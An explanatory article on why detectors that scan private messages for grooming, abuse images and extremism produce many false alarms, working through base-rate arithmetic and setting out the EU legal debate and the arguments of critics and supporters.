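# False alarms in detectors that scan private messages for grooming and extremism: the arithmetic of rare events and what evaluation reports should disclose

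## Scanning private messages and the arithmetic of rare events

Several of the largest messaging and email companies run software over their users' private messages to look for child sexual abuse. Some of it searches for pictures and videos that people have already identified as illegal. Some has the harder task of recognising from text that an adult is grooming a child, which means building a relationship with the child in order to abuse them sexually. Providers and governments have also taken an interest in detecting extremism this way, and in running similar detectors over conversations with AI assistants. In all these settings the harm makes up a tiny share of what the software reads, so a detector that seldom makes a mistake can still produce far more false alarms than true ones.

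### Who scans, and where a flag goes

In the EU this scanning is voluntary. The journalist Markus Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, lists the companies that do it as Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers. They can use two quite different technologies, and much of the argument about false alarms goes wrong when people treat them as one.

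In hash matching, the provider computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of each picture or video that users send and compares it with a database of hashes of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which a specialist organisation has verified. A match means that the file is essentially the same as one that a person has already looked at and judged illegal. Mistakes are possible, because two different files can occasionally share a hash and the database can contain errors. The software does not assess what a file shows, so it cannot find illegal material that is not in the database.

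A learned detector is a classifier, software that learns from labelled examples what the harm tends to look like and then classifies new material. The Council of the EU's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), the interim law that now permits the scanning, allows providers to use hashing for images and videos, and classifiers and other AI for text.

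Software can't detect grooming by checking messages against a list of known examples, because each conversation is new and most of its words are ordinary. A groomer may ask a child whether her parents are home, but so may her friend's mother. Whether a conversation is grooming depends on the ages of the two people and what one of them intends, which software can only estimate. The interim law reflects this limit. It allows software that scans text to look only for patterns that point to possible abuse, and it requires grooming detectors to rely on risk factors such as an age difference and the likely involvement of a child. Harmless messages between a child and an uncle or swimming coach will show both of these factors too.

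Extremism is much the same. A provider can hash a known propaganda video, or even the text of a known manifesto, and find copies of it. But an attempt to recruit someone, or a person's own declaration of support for a violent group, is new text, and a journalist, a historian or a worried friend may write something very similar. A list of suspicious phrases does not solve this problem, because innocent people use those phrases too, so the list has error rates just as a classifier does.

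A classifier scores each conversation, and the software flags those that pass a threshold chosen by the provider. Under the interim law, a provider may report a hash match with known material directly, but a person must confirm a flag for grooming or for a previously unclassified picture before it goes to the authorities. Confirmed cases then go to the police or to an organisation that collects such reports. US law requires the big American companies to report apparent child sexual abuse to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports to police in the United States and other countries. The police decide whether to investigate. Meanwhile, the provider may block the user's account and keep the data for up to 12 months. A user who thinks the provider has made a mistake can complain to the company or go to court.

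A "false alarm" can be a flag that a reviewer rejects, a report that the police reject, or an investigation of an innocent person. These do very different amounts of harm to the person concerned. The arithmetic of rare events applies first to the classifier's flags, before anyone has reviewed them.

### The legal position in the EU

Providers in the EU need an exemption to scan private messages, because the ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of messages. Regulation (EU) 2021/1232 gave them one until 3 April 2026, when it lapsed because the Parliament and the member states had not agreed on an extension. Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue* reported that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced the next day that they would keep scanning. The replacement, Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, allows voluntary scanning until 3 April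 2028. It covers only child sexual abuse, so it gives no basis for scanning for extremism, and it excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and the recipient can read. The permanent rules, which the European Commission proposed in May 2022, are still under negotiation, and grooming is one of the disputed points. The anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) summarises a German diplomatic cable of 18 November that records at least nine governments in favour of letting providers search for grooming as well as for known and new images. France and Hungary call grooming a red line. Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026) reported that the Parliament's negotiators want to limit searches to particular users and known material, with a judge's permission, which would rule out grooming detectors. The member states' ambassadors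 met on 2 December to prepare the next negotiating round, on 8 December 2026. Reuter wrote that afternoon that a deal on the 8th was far from certain, and noted a new proposal from the Irish Council presidency to drop the explicit protection of encrypted messages. Without a deal, the interim law continues to apply until April 2028.

### Ten million conversations

Suppose that a provider scans 10 million conversations and that one in 10,000 of them is grooming. (The true share is uncertain and disputed; this is a round number to calculate with.) The detector catches 90% of the grooming and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. That sounds like a good detector. Its results look like this:

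| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grooming | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 99,990 | 9,899,010 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 100,890 | 9,899,110 | 10,000,000 |

There are 900 true flags and 99,990 false ones. Out of every 112 conversations that the detector flags, about one is grooming.

All the standard measures are calculated from this table. They are based on counts of *units*, the items the detector scores. Here a unit is a conversation, but elsewhere it might be a single message, a user, or a user over some period.

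- *Prevalence*, or the base rate, is the share of all scanned units that really are the harm: 1,000 out of 10 million, or 0.01%.
- *Recall*, which medical writers call sensitivity, is the share of the truly harmful units that the detector flags: 900 out of 1,000, or 90%.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of the harmless units that the detector flags: 99,990 out of 9,999,000, or 1%.
- *Precision* is the share of the flagged units that are truly harmful: 900 out of 100,890, or about 0.9%.
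- The *likelihood ratio* is recall divided by the false positive rate: 90% over 1%, which is 90.
- *Accuracy*, in the strict sense, is the share of all units that the detector classifies correctly: 9,899,910 out of 10 million, or 99.0%.

Politicians and companies often say "accuracy" when they mean one of the other measures, and people dispute what claims like "90 per cent accurate" refer to.

Recall is calculated only from the grooming row of the table and the false positive rate only from the harmless row, so neither changes when grooming becomes rarer or more common. Precision is calculated down a column, which combines both rows, so it depends on their relative sizes. On a test set made up half of grooming and half of harmless conversations, this same detector would have a precision of 98.9%.

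The false positive rate is easily confused with the share of flags that are false. Under the interim law, providers must publish each year "the numbers and ratios of errors (false positives)" of their technologies, but the law does not define the ratio. The detector in the example has a false positive rate of 1%, while 99.1% of its flags are false, and either figure would fit the phrase. The Commission is responsible for drawing up a standard form for these reports and could define the ratio there.

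### Bayes' rule, twice

The general formula for precision takes only a few steps. Call the number of scanned units N. The number of harmful units is N × prevalence, and the detector flags a share of them equal to its recall, so there are N × prevalence × recall true flags. The number of harmless units is N × (1 − prevalence), and the detector flags a share of them equal to its false positive rate. Precision is the true flags divided by all the flags, and N cancels:

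precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

This is Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, applied to a detector. With the example's numbers, the numerator is 0.0001 × 0.9 = 0.00009. The denominator adds 0.9999 × 0.01 = 0.009999 to that, giving 0.010089. Dividing the numerator by the denominator gives 0.0089, or about 0.9%.

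The same formula applies outside messaging. In *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, Bulgakov and Turchin (2026) use it for cardiac arrests in hospital and for consumer complaints that end in a payout. They also point out that accuracy is a poor guide to rare events, because if 1% of cases are positive, a program that always answers "no" is 99% accurate and finds none of them. At the prevalence in the grooming example, a program that never flags anyone would be 99.99% accurate, compared with 99.0% for the detector.

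Bayes' rule has a second form that is easier to do in one's head. Divide the true flags by the false flags, instead of by all the flags, and the result is the odds that a flag is true:

true flags / false flags = (prevalence / (1 − prevalence)) × (recall / false positive rate)

The first factor is the odds of grooming before the detector scores the conversation, here 1 to 9,999. The second is the likelihood ratio, 90. Multiplying them gives 90 to 9,999, or 1 to 111, which is the same 0.9%. As long as most flags are false, a quicker estimate of precision is prevalence times the likelihood ratio, here 0.0001 × 90 = 0.009.

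The odds form also separates prevalence from the likelihood ratio, which the first formula mixes together. Prevalence depends on who uses the service and what they do there, so improving the software will not change it. The likelihood ratio depends on the software and on the kind of harmless conversation it scans. The same detector will have a better ratio when the harmless conversations are about football than when they are sexual chat between consenting adults.

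### The break-even false positive rate

How good would the detector have to be for half its flags to be true? The true flags and the false flags would have to be equal in number, so that prevalence × recall = (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate. When the harm is rare, 1 − prevalence is almost exactly 1, and the condition becomes

break-even false positive rate ≈ prevalence × recall

In the example, the detector's flags would be right as often as wrong if its false positive rate were about 0.009% (0.0001 × 0.9), or one mistake in roughly 11,000 harmless conversations. Its actual rate is one in 100, about 111 times higher. For nine flags in ten to be correct, the rate would have to fall to about 0.001%.

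Better recall barely improves precision here. A detector that caught all 1,000 grooming conversations would still raise 99,990 false alarms, and its precision would rise only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Nearly all the possible improvement in precision has to come from a lower false positive rate. A provider can lower that rate by raising the threshold, but the detector then catches less grooming, and the break-even rate also falls, to 0.005% at a recall of 50%.

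The next table gives the precision of a detector with a recall of 90%, for several prevalences and false positive rates.

| Prevalence | False positive rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 47% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8.3% | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8.3% | 47% |

The same figures recur along the diagonals because precision in the table depends almost entirely on the ratio of prevalence to false positive rate. If the harm is ten times rarer than the provider assumed, cutting the false positive rate tenfold only restores the precision it expected.

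Most people encounter this kind of arithmetic at roughly the prevalence in the top row. Bulgakov and Turchin put cardiac arrest at 1 to 4% of adult hospital stays, and they count anything from 1 to 15% as rare. At 1%, nearly half the alarms from a detector with the example's error rates would be correct. Grooming at 1 in 10,000 is a hundred times rarer than that, and with the same error rates 99 in 100 alarms would be false. So a provider could also improve precision without changing the software, by scanning only a group in which grooming is more common, but it would then miss any grooming outside that group.

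### The base-rate fallacy

A detector that catches 90% of grooming and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless conversations can still be wrong about most of the conversations it flags, because harmless conversations vastly outnumber grooming. Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy. One form of it confuses the probability that a grooming conversation is flagged, which is 90%, with the probability that a flagged conversation is grooming, which is about 0.9% if one conversation in 10,000 is grooming. Similarly, hardly any tall people are professional basketball players, even though nearly all professional basketball players are tall. Another form subtracts the 1% from 100% and treats the remaining 99% as the chance that a flag is correct.

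Percentages make the mistake easy because they leave out their denominators. Here 90% looks much bigger than 1%, but the first is 90% of a thousand conversations and the second is 1% of almost ten million. The comparison is hard to get wrong when the figures are written as counts, 900 against 99,990. Counts also show the size of the service. A false positive rate of 1% sounds no worse for a company that scans ten billion conversations than for one that scans ten million, but the larger company would wrongly flag about 100 million of them.

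Counts also need a clear unit. The figure of 99,990 refers to conversations, each with at least two people, so reviewers could read the private messages of about 200,000 people or more. The number could also be lower, because the same person may appear in a dozen conversations. To judge the effect on people, readers need a count of people, which cannot be worked out from the number of conversations alone.

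The detector in the example still has some value. A flag raises the chance that a conversation is grooming from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 112, while an unflagged conversation has a chance of only about 1 in 99,000. A reviewer who reads only the flagged conversations reads about 1% of the traffic and sees 90% of the grooming. Whether that is reasonable depends on what happens to the people in the 99,990 conversations that involve no grooming, including whether a stranger reading their messages already counts as a harm.

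## The case that scanning everyone's messages will produce mostly false alarms

Critics of mass scanning say any provider should expect roughly the ratio in the example of the ten million conversations, about 111 false alarms for each true one. They argue that better software will not change this much, because there are so many harmless messages and some of them look so much like grooming. People made the same argument about detecting hackers, spies and terrorists long before the EU proposed to scan messages. Supporters of scanning dispute the critics' premises about how rare the harm is, how often good detectors go wrong and how many false alarms remain after human review.

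### Hackers

An intrusion detector is software that searches a computer network's logs for signs of a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson calculated how reliable such software must be to be usable. He imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users and one security officer, who probably has other duties. Its computers write about a million log records a day. He assumed two attempted break-ins a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 records in a million belong to an attack, a prevalence of 1 in 50,000.

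If the detector catches every attack and wrongly flags only 1 harmless record in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are true. If it catches only 70% of attacks at the same false positive rate, 58% of its alarms are still true. As in the grooming example, the false positive rate matters far more. Even if the detector catches every attack, only about 17% of its alarms are true when it wrongly flags 1 harmless record in 10,000, and about 2% when it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate, rather than the ability to recognise attacks, limits what an intrusion detector can do.

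Axelsson also considered the officer who has to answer the alarms. If the detector scores the records in blocks of ten, there are 100,000 blocks a day, and a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 gives about 100 false alarms alongside two real ones. One person could perhaps check that many in a day, but he expected the officer to stop taking them seriously. Nobody had tested this in computer security, so he relied on research into the operators of power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which suggested that most people lose trust in an alarm well before it is wrong half the time.

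Axelsson compared his requirement with published tests and found that several detectors raised between ten and a thousand times too many false alarms. Those that looked for unusual behaviour did worst. The best of those that looked for the signatures of known attacks came close to the requirement, but in the largest test such detectors caught far fewer attacks of kinds that were new to them. The difference between the two types resembles the one between learned detectors and hash matching. Axelsson's prevalence was an assumption, and he wrote that nobody had proved his requirement impossible to meet. He advised comparing false alarms with the number of attacks one expects to find. At the prevalence he assumed, even a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 means 50 false alarms for every break-in.

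### Spies and terrorists

The US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, used polygraph (lie detector) tests to screen its employees for spies. A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the evidence in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). To show what screening would do, the committee imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test more accurate than it expected real screening to be. It then set the threshold for failing in two different places:

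| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Set to spare loyal employees | 2 | 39 | 8 |

With the first threshold, one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. With the second, about one in 20 is, but eight of the ten spies pass and can point to a clean result. The committee concluded that polygraph tests were not accurate enough to justify relying on them to screen employees. Critics of message scanning say providers face the same dilemma when they choose a threshold. Grooming in the example of the ten million conversations is also only a tenth as common as spies are in this table.

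After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government looked for terrorists by searching large collections of phone, travel and purchase records. The best-known project was Total Information Awareness, whose funding Congress ended in 2003. The security technologist Bruce Schneier argued in a 2006 column for *Wired*, *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror*, that such searches could not work. His calculation runs as follows:

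1. Each person in the United States produces about ten events a day that a computer could examine, such as emails, phone calls, purchases and website visits. For 300 million people that is roughly a trillion events a year.
2. Ten of those events are real terrorist plots.
3. The detector misses only 1 plot in 1,000 and wrongly flags 1 harmless event in 100. Schneier called this unrealistically accurate.
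4. One per cent of a trillion is 10 billion false alarms a year, or about 27 million a day.
5. With ten plots to find, that makes a billion false alarms for each real one.

Schneier then cut the assumed false positive rate to one in a million, which he thought absurdly low. The police would still receive about 2,700 false alarms a day while looking for fewer than one plot a month.

Jeff Jonas, an engineer at IBM, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006) that there are also too few terrorist attacks for anyone to learn a reliable pattern from them. Banks, they wrote, can train software to spot credit card fraud because they see thousands of cases. Their objection applies better to violent extremism than to grooming, of which police and researchers hold many recorded examples.

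### Two billion messages a day

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who studies how people understand risk, has done a similar calculation for the EU's proposal, which its opponents call "chat control". heise online's *Unprovoked mass surveillance* gives a version of it. People in Germany send about 3 billion WhatsApp messages a day, which heise lowers to 2 billion for convenience. If one message in a million contains CSAM or grooming, 2,000 messages a day are harmful. A detector that correctly classifies 99.9% of harmful messages and 99.9% of harmless ones would find 1,998 of the harmful messages but also flag almost 2 million harmless ones, about a thousand false alarms for each harmful message found.

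If one message in a million is harmful, a detector that is right 99.999% of the time would still raise ten false alarms for each true one. With a weaker detector, raising the threshold does not help enough. According to heise online, a detector set to find only 80% of the abuse would still raise over 200 false alarms per true find, and one set to find 40% would raise 75. At the same rate of harmful messages, these ratios imply false positive rates of about 0.016% and 0.003%, or one mistake in roughly 6,000 and 33,000 harmless messages. Both cases therefore assume quite a good detector, and the second would miss 60% of the abuse.

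The result depends heavily on the figure of one harmful message in a million. If one in a thousand were harmful, a 99.9% detector would produce equal numbers of true and false flags, so the article is wrong to say that the disproportion would remain.

### Harmless messages that look like grooming

A friend's mother can send a child the same words as a groomer, so critics would doubt a supporter of scanning who replied that a vendor will eventually build a detector with a far lower false positive rate.

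The effect on precision is easy to calculate. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is harmless but reads exactly like grooming. (This figure is only an illustration.) A detector that sees nothing except the text has to treat these conversations and the grooming alike. If it flags 90% of the grooming, it also flags 90% of the look-alikes, and if a higher threshold reduces the first figure to 40%, it reduces the second to 40% as well. Recall therefore cancels out of the formula for precision, and even if the detector makes no other mistakes,

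highest possible precision = prevalence / (prevalence + share of look-alikes)

If one conversation in 10,000 is grooming, precision cannot exceed about 9%. At one in a million, the limit is about 0.1%. A vendor with a better model of the same text would face the same limit. It could raise precision by flagging only the most blatant grooming, but it would miss the rest.

Image detectors have a similar problem. Vera Wilde (2026), in *Chat control proposes one law for two problems*, describes research by the cybercrime prosecutors of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia on classifiers for seized files. The classifiers wrongly flagged 5 to 7% of harmless material. The prosecutors had tuned these research systems to miss as little as possible, so the rate is a poor guide to what a messaging company would achieve. Some of the errors were strange, such as flagging pictures of flowers. Wilde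 explains that a classifier learns whatever patterns in its training examples predict the label, and these may have little to do with the legal meaning of abuse.

Wilde writes that better models, higher thresholds and more reviewers can all reduce the number of false alarms, so she does not consider it the decisive objection. Her main complaint is that nobody can establish beforehand how accurate a detector of new material is, because testing it would require a representative sample of material that, by definition, nobody has identified yet. She compares this with the polygraph, whose proponents, according to the National Academies committee, could not show that it did no net harm. The lack of a representative sample is mainly a problem for measuring recall, since reviewers can usually judge a flagged image or conversation but don't see the abuse that the detector missed.

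### The scientists' letters

Computer scientists have sent EU lawmakers these arguments five times since 2023, by the count in Alvy (2026), *Más de 650 científicos y expertos en seguridad advierten de los peligros*. More than 300 scientists signed the letter of 4 July 2023, according to *Open letter* (2023), published by the digital rights network EDRi. They wrote that scanning the EU messages of a single app "would mean generating millions of errors every day". The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response* quotes this claim and asks what the estimate is based on. One could reach such a number with the heise calculation, in which an error rate of 0.1% on 2 billion messages gives 2 million errors.

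By September 2025, a revised draft of the law covered only images and web addresses, no longer text. Nearly 500 researchers still opposed it, Help Net Security reported in *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*. In *it is simply not feasible to perform detection*, the security engineer Alec Muffett highlighted their central claim, that no filter can scan hundreds of millions of users with acceptable accuracy. The researchers also saw no evidence that AI could distinguish new abuse images from other private pictures, such as those teenagers send each other consensually.

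Denmark, then leading the negotiations among the member states, later changed scanning from compulsory to voluntary in the draft. Eighteen academics replied in November that the bill "still brings high risks to society without clear benefits for children", according to TechRadar's *Chat Control "brings high risks to society" say privacy experts* (2025). A provider that scans voluntarily raises just as many false alarms as one required to scan by law.

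*Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that the latest letter had 594 signatories on 1 December 2026. By the following evening it had more than 650. The signatories argue that an error rate of just a few percentage points would expose the private information of millions of innocent people to review. They also call hash matching that recognises slightly altered copies of a picture "considerably less precise and secure than originally claimed". They want to restrict scanning to suspects whom a judicial authority has identified, as does the European Parliament.

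Scanning only suspects would raise prevalence among the people scanned. heise online points out that doctors similarly invite only people over 50 to bowel and breast cancer screening.

### What the false alarms would cost

A false alarm means that someone reads a private conversation that has nothing to do with abuse. According to the December letter, the flagged data could include photographs, videos and locations, and companies and authorities might store it for years and share it with organisations such as NCMEC. The letter compares this to putting a camera in every living room to detect domestic disputes and sending the footage to the police, who would decide whether each dispute was legal. Teenagers, whom the law is supposed to protect, are especially exposed because a detector that looks for sexual messages involving children will find plenty of their sexting, which the letter describes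 as a normal phase of growing up.

False alarms also use up investigators' time. In 2024 prosecutors in North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open about 2,300 investigations because the people referred to them had done nothing wrong, Wilde reports. Criminals had hijacked these people's social media accounts and posted abuse material from them, so the detectors had correctly flagged the files. A prosecutor still had to read every referral before dropping it. The unit's thirteen prosecutors completed about 14,800 investigations in 2025, more than 1,100 each. Wilde says they are already working at capacity, and a general duty to scan would send them more referrals.

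Critics also expect offenders to adapt. Researchers warned in a September 2025 letter that small changes to an image can get it past the best detectors, and that criminals would quickly find new tricks if scanning became compulsory. The December signatories add that an attacker could deliberately trigger matches against innocent users. Offenders can also move to services that aren't scanned, which would make false alarms a larger share of the alerts on scanned services. If half the groomers in the ten-million-conversation example left, the detector would catch 450 cases instead of 900 and still raise almost 100,000 false alarms.

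## The case that detection works despite the rarity of abuse

Supporters of scanning, including child-protection organisations, the European Commission and the companies that scan, mostly accept the arithmetic. They say that critics put the wrong numbers into it and treat every false alarm as an accusation. Their argument starts from the experience of companies that have been scanning private messages for more than ten years.

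### The alarm over image scanning

Critics once made the same predictions about PhotoDNA, Microsoft's hash-matching tool for images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which uses hash matching to find abuse images and get them taken down, replied to the scientists' 2023 letter that "the false positive apocalypse has never materialized". ECLAG (2026), a coalition of more than 80 children's rights organisations, sees "no evidence of widespread false positives or wrongful prosecutions".

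PhotoDNA shrinks each image to a small greyscale version, picks out its main features and calculates a hash from them. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), two experts at NCMEC must agree that an image shows abuse before its hash enters the centre's database. Hany Farid, who helped to create PhotoDNA, told the US Congress in 2019 that its false positive rate in tests was no more than 1 in 50 billion.

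A false match rate that low keeps flags reliable even when the harm is very rare. Microsoft processed over 11.7 billion items worldwide in 2023 and identified about 32,000 of them as abuse, according to the European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025). That is about one in 366,000, far rarer than grooming in the example of ten million conversations. Yet at Farid's rate of 1 in 50 billion, the expected number of false matches across all 11.7 billion items is less than one. His figure does not cover errors in the database.

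This record is for hash matching. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Snapchat and TikTok were also describing hash matching when they said in March 2026 that their system "ensures high-precision detection", as The Record reported. The European Commission's *Comments of the services of the Commission*, a 2023 reply to a critical study, offers different evidence for learned detectors. It says that companies already use them at scale. NCMEC received more than 67,000 reports of grooming worldwide in 2022, and most of them came from messaging companies' own detection. This is good evidence that companies can run grooming detectors, but it doesn't show how many of the reports were correct.

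### Setting the threshold high

A provider can choose a false positive rate below 1%. ECLAG wrote in *Myth Busting & Facts on the proposed Regulation on Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) that companies can set the threshold extremely high, and that developers teach image classifiers to tell abuse from other images by also training them on adult pornography and innocent family pictures. The Commission's impact assessment cites a classifier from Thorn, a US organisation that develops child-protection software. At one setting, 99.9% of the files it flags are abuse, and it finds 80% of the abuse in the test data. On this view the detector is well worth having even though it misses a fifth of the abuse, because nobody would otherwise find the rest.

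Thorn's figure comes from bench tests, and precision falls when the harm is rarer in real traffic than in the test. ECLAG also overstates what high thresholds achieve. It argues that providers tune for precision so that "all children suffering sexual abuse are effectively protected", but it explains in the same passage that precision trades off against recall, so a very high threshold misses some of those children.

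The Commission adds that providers have their own reasons to keep errors down, because they pay the reviewers, handle the complaints and suffer the bad publicity. It also wrote that NCMEC or the police would quickly notice if a tool made many mistakes.

### Reviewers between the flag and the police

Supporters see a flag as a prompt for human review. The Commission's impact assessment says this review brings the error rate "close to zero". Under the Commission's proposed permanent law, a new EU Centre would also check providers' reports before the police saw them. It would tell providers when their tools were making mistakes, and the providers would have to fix them.

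Levy and Robinson (2022), who were both technical experts in British intelligence and cyber security, argue in *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* that reading messages can spare innocent people a more intrusive investigation. They considered the alternative of flagging accounts from metadata alone, such as who contacts whom and when. That would give the police little more than a probability, and Levy and Robinson doubted that a judge would authorise an investigation on that basis. If one did, officers might have to arrest the suspect, follow them or search their home to find out whether the tip was true. A moderator who reads part of one conversation intrudes much less and may find something that clears the person.

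The current review by companies and NCMEC still passes many irrelevant reports to police. Germany's federal police, the BKA, gets more than 500 reports a day from NCMEC, and only slightly more than half are relevant under criminal law, as Meister reported in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (2026). Some of the rest may concern material that is illegal elsewhere but legal in the EU. The Commission's staff expect the EU Centre to reduce such reports by supplying only indicators of material that is illegal in the EU.

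### Whole conversations and combined signals

The heise online calculation scores each WhatsApp message separately, but grooming detectors can assess whole conversations. A tool that Microsoft developed with several chat and gaming companies rates a conversation on a series of characteristics and combines the ratings into one probability. *Tools to combat online harms* (2025), a report by the consultancy PUBLIC for the British children's charity NSPCC, divides grooming into four stages: targeting and approach, gaining trust, isolating the child, and maintaining control. A single message from any stage can look harmless, but a sequence that runs through all four is harder to explain as innocent.

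Supporters can answer the argument about look-alikes by pointing out that it assumes the detector uses only the text. A detector that also uses the account's behavior has more evidence. One offender in the Commission's impact assessment targeted more than 5,000 children, far more than a friend's mother would message. Providers can also search where abuse is more likely, and some look for new abuse images only in accounts that have already shared known ones.

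Dan Sexton, chief technology officer of the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds abuse images and gets them removed, compares the combination of methods to stacked slices of Swiss cheese. In *Separating fact from fiction*, Sexton (2026) says each method has holes but the others cover them. The holes stand for missed abuse. If any one layer can raise a flag, adding layers finds more abuse but also produces more false alarms. If every layer has to agree, false alarms fall but more abuse is missed. Human review works in the second way, as would a rule that required both a suspicious text and a suspicious account.

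Experts whom the Commission consulted for its impact assessment wrote that detecting text-based threats produced more false positives than detecting images and videos.

### What happens when detection stops

Abused children often tell nobody. The Commission's impact assessment reports that in four cases out of five the abuser is someone the child knows and trusts or depends on, and that authorities frequently learn of the abuse only because the offender shares pictures or approaches other children online. In one German case, police rescued a boy of 10 and a girl of 13 whose father had abused them 42 times before a provider detected the images. The investigation of the man who targeted 5,000 children also began with a report from Facebook. He had abused 52 of them, some as young as four.

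ECLAG's main evidence comes from 2021, when a gap in EU law led Facebook to stop detection in the EU for ten months. The amount of abuse material found and removed fell by 58%. The Commission similarly compares two Facebook services. Messenger, which was not end-to-end encrypted, produced more than 11 million reports to NCMEC in 2019. WhatsApp, which was end-to-end encrypted, made only 400,000 reports in 2020, although it banned over 300,000 accounts a month on suspicion of sharing abuse material. In most cases it could not see enough to justify a report.

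After the law lapsed again in April 2026, Meister found that the BKA was still receiving over 10,000 reports a month. The BKA had warned of a drastic fall, but the drop was slight and the police could not link it to the lapse. Meister concluded that the EU law was unnecessary. But the largest companies had kept scanning, so the episode is weak evidence of what happens when detection stops. The 2021 figure is better evidence, although it counts material rather than children, and the police may already have known about some of the children in it.

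### The cost of a missed child

The Canadian Centre complained that the scientists asked for "an acceptable number" of errors without specifying one. It suspected that they meant zero, a standard that nobody applies to radar guns, airport scanners or sniffer dogs. Belts and keys cause most airport alarms, and passengers accept these alarms because the check takes a minute and a missed bomb would be catastrophic.

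Decision theory has a standard way to work out an acceptable number. Suppose that a conversation has a probability p of being grooming. Let C_m be the cost of a missed case and C_f the cost of a false alarm. If a reviewer reads the conversation, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_f. If nobody reads it, the expected cost is p × C_m. Reading it is better when p × C_m is larger than (1 − p) × C_f, which rearranges to

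p > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

Detection is worthwhile as long as there are fewer than C_m / C_f false alarms for each true one. If a missed case is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the limit is 1,000 false alarms per true one, or a precision of 1 in 1,001. In the example of the ten million conversations, there are 111 false alarms per true one. At that ratio of harms, missing all 1,000 grooming conversations would be as bad as a million false alarms. With the detector, the 100 cases it misses are as bad as 100,000 false alarms, and the actual false alarms add 99,990, so the total harm falls by about 80% even though only 0.9% of flags are correct.

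The cut-off applies to each conversation, so many flags can miss it even when the average flag meets it. Conversations that score just above the threshold are less likely to be grooming than the average flag, and some may fall below 1 in 1,001 even though the average is 1 in 112. A provider that followed the rule would raise the threshold until the lowest-scoring flag was just worth reading.

Providers can also make false alarms less harmful. The NSPCC report suggests that software could warn users when a message they receive looks unsafe. A mistaken warning doesn't have to show anyone's messages to a stranger, so warnings make sense at a much lower probability of abuse than human review does.

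### What the cost rule leaves out

The rule assumes that a reviewer is always free to read the next conversation. Suppose a provider's staff can read only 10,000 of the 100,890 flagged conversations. If they pick at random, they will find about 89 of the 900 true cases. Every false alarm they read then takes the place of another conversation that might have been a true case, so C_f rises with the length of the queue. The provider would do better to start with the highest-scoring conversations, and flagging more low-scoring ones would not help.

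The rule also assumes that every true flag prevents the harm. If only one in ten leads someone to protect a child, the average true flag is worth 100 false alarms instead of 1,000. The detector in the example raises 111 false alarms for each true one, so it would no longer be worth running.

Levy and Robinson themselves write that a false accusation could do significant harm. No single value of C_f fits both a false accusation and a reviewer's glance at a chat, so a provider would need a separate cut-off for each step, low for reading a conversation and far higher for blocking an account or calling the police. Adding up harms also hides who suffers them. When a stranger reads a teenager's sexual messages, the teenager gains nothing from the rescue of a child elsewhere. Scanning also affects the privacy of every user, including those it never flags, and C_f does not include that effect.

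Supporters reply that the critics leave some people out of their assessment. *We Are Those Children*, a statement by the survivor group Phoenix 11, objected that the scientists appeared not to have consulted any survivors before writing their letter.

### The Commission's conclusions in November 2025

The Commission had to assess whether the interim law was proportionate, meaning whether it fairly balanced protecting children with protecting users' privacy. In its November 2025 report, it found that material software flags as possible CSAM is "overwhelmingly confirmed as such upon human review", and that false positives are as rare as 1 in 50 billion for some tools. It wrote that the data on proportionality were "insufficient to provide a definitive answer" but that there were "no indications that the derogation is not proportionate".

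Farid's estimate of 1 in 50 billion is for PhotoDNA, so it applies only to hash matching. The finding that reviewers overwhelmingly confirm flags is about images and videos, and the best evidence for it also comes from hash matching, where Google's reviewers confirmed about 99% of matches. Yubo was the only provider to give figures for learned detectors. Its moderators confirmed 87% of its grooming flags in 2024, still far more than the 1 in 112 in the example.

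The conclusion on proportionality covers both technologies, and the evidence for it is thin. Providers gave the Commission no information on whether they had used the least intrusive methods available. The Commission declined to apply a numerical standard based on the number of children rescued, because abuse damages a child's life so severely, but it noted that member states had identified thousands of children. Germany reported by far the most, 19,344 in 2024, but its figure includes children whom the police found without a provider's report and cases unrelated to the internet. Austria, which counted only children identified from NCMEC reports, reported six.

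## What a published accuracy figure measures

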